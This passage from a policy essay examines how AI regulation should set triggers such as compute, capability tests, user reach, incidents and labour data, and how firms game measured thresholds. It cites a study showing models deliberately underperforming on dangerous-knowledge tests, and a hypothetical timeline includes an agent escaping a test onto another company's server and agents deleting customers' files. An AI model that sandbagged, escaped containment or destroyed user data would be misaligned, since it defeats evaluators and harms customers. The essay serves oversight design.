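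A demand for more evidence can also become an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that opponents of regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used similar language to protect those industries. The paper argues that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence. This answers much of the case against acting early, because a duty to disclose information is less likely than a ban to entrench a mistaken theory of the danger.

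*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a duty. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the compute and data used, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could halt its sale quickly by suspending its registration. Registration would take effect early, but much of its value would come later, by shortening the last steps of the lag. It would be less effective against copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

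### The loss from waiting and the cost of acting

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let H be the size of a harm, p the chance that it occurs during the lag, and r the share of the expected harm that an early rule would prevent. C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits that people lose because of it. Acting early is worthwhile if:

p × r × H > C

The break-even chance is therefore C / (r × H). The figures below are invented.

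| Harm and early rule | H | r | C | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad financial advice; outside approval of every chatbot update | $200 million | 50% | $150 million | 150% |
| A catastrophic attack; notification and safety tests | $1 trillion | 10% | $100 million | 0.1% |
| A catastrophic attack; a one-year delay for every large model | $1 trillion | 50% | $100 billion | 20% |

In the first case, waiting is better even if the harm is certain, because the rule costs more than the harm it would prevent. In the other two, the better choice depends on the chance of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate such chances reliably, since there are no similar past events to count and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If informed guesses ran from 0.01 to 10 percent, the one-year delay would not be worth its cost at any of them. The notification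 and tests would be worthwhile above 0.1 percent, so people whose guesses fell on either side of that figure would still disagree about them.

Changing the other assumptions can reverse these results. If the tests prevented only 1 percent of the expected harm, their break-even chance would rise to 1 percent. If the attack cost $100 trillion, the break-even chance for the one-year delay would fall to 0.2 percent. There is no agreed dollar figure for the loss from human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that officials regularly revise rules by default and use scenario planning for such extreme risks.

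A shorter lag lowers p, which weakens the case for acting early. If the monthly risk is small and constant, cutting the lag from 20 months to 5 reduces p to about a quarter of its value. Difficulty of repeal raises C. The table includes the cost of only one year of notification and tests, but if the legislature kept them for ten years, they would cost $1 billion. If the last nine years prevented no further harm, the break-even chance would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. An expiry date would limit that cost.

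The calculation leaves out what officials learn while they wait. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes learning in a simple model of climate policy, in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate will respond. Waiting can be best if the planner learns fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. How fast officials learn about AI depends partly on what companies must report, so a legislature that decides to wait has a strong reason to require reporting immediately.

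## How firms and governments manipulate measured thresholds

Reports are only useful if the figures in them are true, and a threshold gives companies a reason to bend the figures. Suppose stricter duties begin at 45 million users and a service has 46 million. Its owner could avoid them in four ways:

- change the activity, by closing enough accounts to get below the threshold
- change only the measurement, by choosing a counting method that gives 44 million
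- publish no figure
- decide that the law does not cover this type of service, so its user count is irrelevant

Closing accounts may be what legislators wanted, if fewer users means less harm. The other three behaviours leave the harm unchanged and mislead officials about it. Researchers have measured all four in other fields, and a remedy that works against one often fails against another.

### Banks that shrink in December

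A global bank's systemic importance score depends on its position at the end of the year. A bank can lower its score by cutting its business in late December and restoring it in January, even though its activity over the year barely changes. Regulators call this window-dressing. The benefit can be large, because moving down one bucket usually lowers a bank's capital requirement by 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of them.

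A drop in December may not be caused by the score, since markets are quiet over the holidays and other rules and taxes also use year-end figures. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separates these causes by comparing banks with scores close to a bucket boundary to banks that had little to gain from a small cut. It uses quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, covering 97 percent of the world's privately traded derivatives.

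Before the capital surcharges took effect in 2016, the two groups of banks behaved much alike. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end than the other group did. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the reduction, measured by the contracts' face value, to the scoring system. That is about 5 percent of global activity and half of the total year-end drop, although the derivatives indicator makes up only a fifteenth of the score. They also found a similar but statistically weaker pattern in repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities.

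These cuts affect which banks face stricter rules. Naylor and colleagues cite a study that compared European banks' year-end scores with estimates from the neighbouring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower requirements than they would have had without the cuts, and three avoided the global list.

Because the score is relative, one bank's cut raises the other banks' scores. Suppose ten banks each hold €1,000 billion of derivatives, so each has a 10 percent share. If one cuts its holdings to €700 billion for the reporting date, its share falls to 7.2 percent and each other bank's share rises to 10.3 percent. Banks that mainly serve households find it harder to make such cuts than banks that mainly trade, so they are more likely to end up with higher scores.

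ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), which the derivatives trade association wrote with two other industry groups, argues that the concern about window dressing lacks robust evidence. But the contrast between banks near a boundary and banks far from one is fairly strong evidence, though outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the data on individual banks are confidential.

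### French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a profit-sharing plan and a works council, an elected body that represents staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax returns from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year. It found that the number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees, which suggested that many firms had stopped growing to avoid the duties.

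The researchers inferred the cost of the duties from the excess of firms with just under 50 employees and the shortage of firms above that size. They estimated that it was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They calculated a total loss of 3.4 percent of national output, taking into account that French wages do not fall easily. Supporters of a 2019 law that softened the thresholds cited this research.

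However, employers report their own headcount on tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each firm's headcount from the social security records that employers must file for every worker. The peak at 49 disappeared, so many of the firms had apparently kept hiring and simply under-reported their headcount on the tax return.

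Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that the share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, and honest mistakes would not bring so many firms to exactly 49.

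An employer risked heavy fines for errors in its social security records but practically nothing for a wrong headcount on its tax return. The legal test for a works council used a more complicated count of full-time equivalents. But the tax headcount was usually the only figure the public could see, so unions had to rely on it to find firms that ought to have a council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the headcount declared on the tax return passed 49.

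The economic cost of the French rules is still disputed. Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates when they used the social security data, because their result depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the peak just below 50 workers. But if many firms had refused to hire a fiftieth worker, the peak would probably appear in those data too.

### Injuries missing from the log

American employers must keep a log of serious workplace injuries. A high injury rate can lead to an inspection, higher insurance premiums or lost contracts, so employers have reasons to leave injuries out. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the logs of 38 contractors at a large construction site with separate injury records from the same site. It also surveyed 1,390 of the workers about how seriously their employers took safety.

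Contractors with poor ratings had left out 81 percent of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47 percent for contractors with better ratings. At those rates, a poorly rated contractor with 20 injuries and a better-rated one with 8 would each record about four, so they would look equally safe under a trigger based on logged injuries.

The study covered one site and could not establish how many omissions were deliberate. Some workers may have kept quiet to protect their jobs or a team bonus. Under-reporting in medicine has a different main cause, since a doctor who reports a side effect usually loses only time.

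### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer used no software covered by the law, decided that its software fell outside the definition, or ignored the law.

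An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that many of the absences were not innocent. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants often do not know that software rejected them.

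### What AI companies could do

There is no well-documented case of an AI company deliberately keeping its user numbers below a regulatory threshold. Few such thresholds apply to AI yet, so companies have had little reason to try. Most of what follows is conjecture about motives, although several of the practices are already common.

A developer could stay below a threshold by splitting its users among model versions. If the threshold were 10 million users per model, a developer with 24 million chatbot users could run three slightly different versions with 8 million users each. Developers already send different questions to different models to save money, so officials would struggle to tell evasion from ordinary engineering. Counting users of the whole service, or of all versions derived from the same model, would remove the advantage of splitting them.

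Developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies and other software firms. A developer with 300 such partners might truthfully report 300 customers while 40,000 businesses used its model. This would happen even if nobody meant to avoid the law. To measure reach, a legislature has to count the partners' customers too.

Developers of open models lack full usage records, but they probably don't release their models to escape a reporting duty, because giving away a valuable model would be an expensive way to do so. A more plausible tactic is to avoid collecting figures that the developer could obtain, such as use on its own servers. The EU's court discouraged this in the Zalando case by allowing the Commission to count every visitor. For an open model, regulators may have no larger total to use instead.

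Defining incidents narrowly is the form of manipulation that comes closest to a documented case in AI. As of mid-September 2026, OpenAI had not filed a formal EU report on the RubyGems episode. This could mean that the company is interpreting its duties as narrowly as it can, or that it is honestly reading a law that requires actual harm.

The evidence on layoffs is also ambiguous. Many employers have blamed AI for job cuts, but none did so on New York's official notices in the first year that the form asked about automation. Some employers may hide AI's role from officials, and others may exaggerate it to impress investors. Fewer companies would name AI if a trigger then obliged them to pay for retraining, and more would name it if the trigger entitled their former staff to extra benefits at public expense.

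### Compute and capability triggers

Companies can manipulate the other kinds of trigger too. Schuett and colleagues found that some experts considered training compute easy to measure and verify, while others thought companies could game it.

The clearest documented case is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a performance threshold and a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip that calculated just as fast but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 complied with the rule and still gave Chinese customers most of what the rule was meant to deny them. A year later the government removed the transfer-speed test from the rule.

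A developer could also get under the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without changing its model. Suppose training takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 2 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. If the developer made that data accessible to everyone, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁴. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this.

Capability triggers depend on tests, and a company that runs its own tests can influence the results. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

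An AI developer could cheat less openly by using weak prompts, giving the model few tools or stopping tests after a reassuring result. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that deliberate underperformance is technically possible. Leading models instructed to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge did so while still performing well on ordinary questions. The experiment does not show that any developer has done this to avoid regulation, but the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

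| Behaviour | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Impact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the activity | Train just below the threshold and use more compute when answering | Remove the dangerous skill | Limit the number of users |
| Change only the measurement | Move computation into categories that do not count | Test with weak prompts | Split users among versions |
| Do not report | Conceal a training run | Do not run the test, or withhold the result | Leave incidents out |
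| Decide the rule does not apply | Argue that the model is not general-purpose | Argue that the skill is not the one the law describes | Argue that an incident was not serious |

Compute is probably harder to hide than capability or impact, at least when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company keeps its own records of usage so it can bill for it. Test results are easier to manipulate, since they depend on how hard the tester tries. Impact measures vary widely in how easy they are to hide. A company would struggle to hide 100 million users from advertisers, payment firms and app stores, but it could easily hide an incident that only its own staff had seen.

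### Rivals, campaigners and governments

People outside a company can also inflate a measured number. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student produced 7.7 million.

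The number of comments the commission received did not determine whether a legal duty applied. An incident trigger would be a more tempting target because it would require far fewer reports. If six in a quarter were enough, a rival could invent them in an afternoon, using a language model to vary the wording. There are no known cases of this with AI incidents. Campaigners might also encourage many real users to report at once, which would raise the total without any deception.

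To catch fake reports, a regulator could require each report to include the time, the model version and a copy of the conversation, then check it against the developer's logs. The regulator would need direct access to those logs, because a developer has an interest in calling true reports false. Fake reports also do less damage if reaching the threshold only starts an investigation.

Governments can also benefit from keeping a measurement below a threshold. After defaulting on its debt, Argentina gave creditors securities that paid out in years of strong economic growth. For 2013, growth had to exceed about 3.2 percent. Preliminary figures, using 1993 as the base year for prices, showed growth of 4.9 percent. The government then switched to a 2004 base year, announced growth of 3 percent and made no payment for that year.

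Updating a twenty-year-old base year is normal statistical practice, so the change alone does not prove bad faith. The investors sued over how the contract should treat the change, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.3 billion. A law that depends on an unemployment rate could cause a similar dispute if statisticians redefined unemployment, especially if a few tenths of a point determined whether millions of people received benefits.

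Political pressure on statistics can also be more direct. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. The next month the Department of Agriculture said it would end its annual report on how many American households struggle to afford food. Neither event shows that anyone falsified a number, but a trigger cannot work if the government stops publishing the figure it depends on. The statute could name a substitute in advance, or keep existing duties in force until one is available.

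### Averages over the year

Regulators can counter window-dressing, where a firm briefly lowers a measure before it is counted, by averaging the measure over the year. The AI Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Suppose a developer has 12,000 for eleven months and suspends 3,000 little-used accounts in December. A year-end count gives 9,000, but the monthly average is 11,750. Even if the developer suspended every account in December, the average would still be 11,000. To get below the threshold, it would have to serve fewer businesses for much of the year.

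More frequent measurement makes a threshold harder to evade. If a regulator averaged four quarter-end figures, a company could lower its average by cutting its activity on just four days a year. European banks could calculate their leverage, which compares capital with total exposures, from quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. Research that Naylor and colleagues cite found that European banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those countries did.

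In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year. It favoured daily figures as the default but invited comments on less frequent ones (The Full FX, *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*). It also asked which banks the requirement should cover. The Committee saw advantages in including more banks, because each bank's score depends on the other banks' figures (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024).

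On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing, along with a consultation on the wider scoring method. Its short description of the amendments does not mention averaging or make clear whether it adopted the 2024 proposal unchanged.

Averaging does not prevent false reporting, because firms can misreport the average itself. The headcount on French tax returns was already an average of four quarter-end figures, and employers declared a number below the true one. Averages also respond slowly to growth, as they did for ChatGPT search. A law could use the higher of the annual average and the latest three-month average. This would cover a growing service sooner without rewarding a firm for cutting its figure in December.

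### Audits, whistleblowers and independent data

An audit can catch a false figure if the auditor has no reason to please the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

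The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. But it suggests that requiring firms to hire an outside auditor is not enough. For AI, a regulator could choose the auditor, charge the developer a fixed fee and recount a sample of users itself.

Auditors have more trouble detecting missing reports because they may not know what to look for, but employees often do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI models. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

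Protecting whistleblowers may be less effective than paying them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, so payment may not explain the whole gap. Rewards could also encourage weak claims, which officials would have to sort from good ones.

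The French research suggests that officials could gather evidence more cheaply by using data that someone already collects for another purpose. Payroll records were reliable partly because workers' pensions depended on them and errors brought fines. For AI, officials could compare a developer's user count with records from cloud companies, payment processors and app stores. Contracts reported by business customers, like those that European banks must register, would help officials track use through intermediaries. None of these sources would reveal much about a model that a company uses only internally.

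Combining several measures makes evasion harder. If a law applied to any service that passed a threshold for users, revenue or tasks, a company would have to keep all three figures down to avoid it. The benefit is limited because one tactic can defeat several measures at once. A company that split its service among subsidiaries would lower all three figures for each one, unless the law counted the subsidiaries together. Each extra measure also brings more low-risk companies under the law.

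Legislators can also reduce the reward for manipulation by making obligations increase gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. A bank with a systemic importance score of 232 and €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets can reduce its required capital by €5 billion by cutting its score three points, because the requirement rises by 0.5 percentage points at 230, where bucket 2 begins. If the requirement instead rose evenly by 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points of score, the same cut would reduce required capital by €150 million. Some duties, such as incident reporting, can't be scaled this way, but a regulator could gradually increase the number of audits or the size of a fee as use grows.

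## Matching triggers to obligations

A law does not have to use the same trigger for everything. It can use planned compute to decide who must notify the government, user numbers to decide who must pay for audits, and incident reports to decide whom officials investigate. The main limit is timing, because a duty can only depend on a fact that someone knows before the company has to perform it. Many duties also take time to prepare, so a workable trigger has to satisfy:

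K + P ≤ N

It must be clear that a duty applies early enough for the company to prepare before the duty has to be working. If a developer will start training on 1 January and needs six months to secure its data centre, it must be clear by the previous 1 July that the duty applies. A compute estimate can be ready by then, but test results cannot, because the model has not been trained yet.

A law can partly overcome this limit by applying the duty to the developer's next model. If a company's chatbot has 80 million users this year, the law could require the company to test next year's model before releasing it. California already uses the previous year's revenue in this way. The method doesn't work for new developers, who have no earlier users to count.

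### Which trigger suits which duty

| Duty | When it has to be working | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the government | Before training | Planned compute or research spending |
| Protecting the model's parameters | From the start of training | Planned compute or research spending, with stronger protection if tests show dangerous skills |
| Testing before release | Before release or risky internal use | Compute, research spending, or the reach of earlier models |
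| Independent audits | Regularly | Compute for safety procedures, reach for effects on users |
| Access for outside researchers | Once there are effects to study | Reach |
| Investigation | Soon after the first credible sign of danger | Incident reports, including near misses |
| Withdrawal | Before the harm spreads | Confirmed incidents or test results |
| Support for workers | Soon after people lose their jobs | Unemployment, or employment in an industry |

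Obligations should suit a trigger's accuracy as well as its timing. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, observe that rules are blunter the closer they apply to the chips and data that go into a model. A trigger that applies before training will cover many harmless models, so it suits duties that waste little money on those models. Notification clearly qualifies. Security costs more, but a developer with a valuable model already has reasons to protect it from theft. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but finds training security the least controversial of the current proposals.

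Test results can be used to decide which developers have further obligations, but not which developers must test in the first place. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers publish test results for any model that is materially more capable than those they have already released, or that has materially weaker safeguards. With this trigger, no one has to revise a numerical threshold as models improve. However, a developer that released ten small improvements in a row might never trigger it, because no single improvement would be material. The framework would also require a general risk report every six months, which would make up for much of this weakness.

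A testing deadline set at release is sometimes too late, because developers use unreleased models for their own research. Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate a model before using it to build its successor, but he doubts that their own assessment would be enough.

User numbers work well as a trigger for requiring research access. Outsiders can't learn much about how a chatbot affects teenagers until many teenagers use it, so regulators lose little by waiting. Withdrawal after an incident works only for closed models. For open models, the decision that matters comes before release and has to depend on tests.

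Support for workers can start late and still help, but retraining works better before a layoff. In May 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to report on "early economic warning signals of future labor disruptions", according to Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts*. The order also asks for changes to the state's layoff notice law and a review of the safety net (DLA Piper, 2026). If the agencies find reliable signals, the state could use them to decide when to open training courses, and the courses would do little harm if the layoffs never came.

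### Either, both or one after the other

Legislators can combine two triggers so that a duty applies when either is met, or only when both are. They can also use one trigger to open an inquiry and base the final decision on a more careful test. The choice affects how many dangerous models the law misses and how many harmless ones it covers.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones. A compute trigger covers 80 of the dangerous models and 100 of the harmless ones, while a reach trigger covers 60 dangerous models and 200 harmless ones. Within each group, meeting one trigger is independent of meeting the other. A careful test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models tested and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

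| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Careful tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Reach alone | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| Either | 8 | 280 | 0 |
| Both | 52 | 20 | 0 |
| Compute, then the test | 28 | 5 | 180 |
| Either, then the test | 17 | 14 | 372 |

The last rule misses fewer dangerous models than compute alone and covers far fewer harmless ones, but someone has to pay for 372 tests. That expense isn't justified if the duty is only to send a notification, so "either" is the better rule in that case. But covering 280 harmless models would be indefensible if the duty is to withdraw a product.

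These results depend heavily on the two triggers being independent. If the 20 dangerous models below the compute threshold are all small models that companies keep to themselves, none will have many users. The reach trigger then won't catch any of them, and "either" will still miss all 20.

A rule that requires two triggers can apply only when both facts are known, so adding user numbers to a compute trigger would prevent regulators from acting before release. Anthropic's framework avoids this delay by combining compute with the company's finances. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The spending test would include well-funded laboratories whose low revenue exempts them from California's heavier duties.

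### Graduated steps and exit rules

A law can also add duties in steps. A service might have to report incidents from its first customer, open its data to researchers at 10 million users and pay for audits at 45 million. Each step is small enough that avoiding it is hardly worth the lost business. More steps would give companies and officials more boundaries to argue over, so two or three are probably enough.

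Every step needs a rule for when its duties end. If a duty starts at 10 million users and ends below 10 million, a service that alternates monthly between 10.2 and 9.8 million would keep moving in and out of scope, hiring and dismissing auditors each time. The usual remedy is to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold. For example, the duty could start at 10 million users and end only below 8 million.

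The gap between the threshold for gaining duties and the threshold for losing them should be wider than the normal fluctuation in the user count. A very wide gap is unfair, because two rivals with 9 million users each would have different duties only because one used to be larger. The Digital Services Act uses time instead of a gap, and a service must stay below 45 million users for a whole year to lose its extra duties. A law could combine the two by requiring a service to stay below a lower threshold for a shorter period.

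A compute trigger needs a different exit rule, because the amount of compute used to train a model never falls. A developer can exit only if it shows that the model is harmless or no longer in use, or if the government raises the threshold. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. An annual review takes little effort and would at least require the agency to decide whether an old threshold still makes sense.

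Where incidents trigger stricter duties, the law could end those duties after a period without incidents. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with an average of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to about 5 percent when rT reaches 3. A service that used to have one incident a month would need three months without any before officials could be fairly confident that it had improved, and a service that had one a year would need three years. Even then, the stricter duties may be what prevented incidents. Officials could remove one duty at a time and keep incident reporting until last, so that they would notice if incidents resumed.

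Lorica describes proposals to keep developers from using a new model in their own research until the public has used it for three to nine months. He objects that ordinary use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. That is a good reason to base the decision to lift a restriction on evidence from the setting where the danger would arise.

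### The export-control order of June 2026

Fixed thresholds cannot cover every danger, so legislators often let officials decide individual cases. Officials can use this power very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By comparison, ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act will begin about 20 months after it passed the user threshold.

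The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The law firm calls using these grounds for a worldwide restriction unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also long held that using software remotely, without receiving it, was not an export.

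In effect, this was a capability trigger that a single demonstration had met. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. If Anthropic was right, a written standard would have applied to its rivals' models too, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those.

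Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global reported. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office had asked whether the department had followed the law's procedure for consulting other agencies and the public. The courts could review the order only afterwards, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

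The order set no conditions for lifting it and applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Two weeks later Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place and let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department ended the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer would therefore have learned little about how to avoid such an order or get one lifted. Mayer Brown suggest that the department could publish the technical parameters that concern it, which would make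 the improvised power more like an ordinary capability threshold.

### Anthropic's draft bill and California's proposals

Four months later, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public, and it went almost to the other extreme. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of the model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

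The bill's figures resemble an impact trigger, but officials would have to prove harm before it happened. Tests might show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon without showing that anyone was about to make one. The bill would probably make wrongful shutdowns rare but leave some dangerous models on sale.

Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, which is partly why critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the court would seldom hear about a dangerous model.

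An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the framework lists broader options. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator, which is much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. In an emergency, a temporary order could take effect immediately and expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

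California's proposals of 18 November would give officials more freedom. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

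| Power | Evidence required | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Commerce Secretary | Lawsuit afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court hears the case before any block |
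| California's recommendations | An emergency, which the governor's announcement does not define | State officials | None described in the announcement |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a shutdown can be authorised in one sentence, but it is harder to settle what evidence justifies one and whether the procedure works. California would at least require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. Under a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order corrective action after determining that a covered incident had occurred, and could fine companies that disobeyed up to $20 million a day (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Requiring an incident is clearer than granting a general power over emergencies, but the power would come too late for a danger that officials had discovered in tests.

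The temporary order in Anthropic's framework looks like the best of these designs. Officials could stop a model within hours based on a written finding, and a mistake would last days or weeks rather than until the government changed its mind. The law would still need ordinary triggers alongside it, because officials can easily leave a discretionary power unused, as the American council that designates financial companies did for a decade.

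### One model on a single timeline

Suppose a developer builds a model that can carry out long tasks and find flaws in software. It has 2 million users at release, and use doubles every four months. The law in this example uses five triggers:

- compute of more than 10²⁵ FLOP
- tests that show a dangerous skill
- 10 million users, reported every quarter, with four months to prepare
- one credible report of an escape, or six reports of lesser incidents in a quarter
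- employment in an industry 10 percent below its expected level

| Months from release | What happens | Trigger met | Duties that can still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | The developer plans to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute | Notification, security, preparation of tests |
| −2 | Tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks | Capability | Stronger security, limits on internal use, safeguards or a delay |
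| −1 | An agent escapes from a test and enters another company's server | Incident, by a single report | Investigation, better containment before release |
| 0 | Release, with 2 million users | None | Earlier duties continue |
| 5 | Officials receive the sixth report in a quarter of agents deleting customers' files | Incident, by count | Investigation, a correction for all users |
| 9 | Use passes 10 million, but the latest report shows 9.5 million | None yet | Earlier duties continue |
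| 12 | The next report shows 16 million | Reach | Preparation for audits and research access |
| 16 | The reach duties begin, with 32 million users | Reach, already met | Audits, research access |
| 24 | Official figures show call-centre employment 10 percent below its expected level | Labour | Retraining, longer unemployment benefits |

The deleted files show why early triggers are not enough. The developer tested for attacks on networks but missed a more ordinary fault. The investigation in month 5 comes too late for the customers who have lost data, but it protects nearly 5 million current users and everyone who joins later. Waiting for the reach trigger would have delayed any outside scrutiny by another eleven months.

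The escape in month −1 is observed before release, so an incident trigger can sometimes take effect as early as a capability trigger. The incident trigger works only if the developer, or the company whose server the agent entered, reports the escape.

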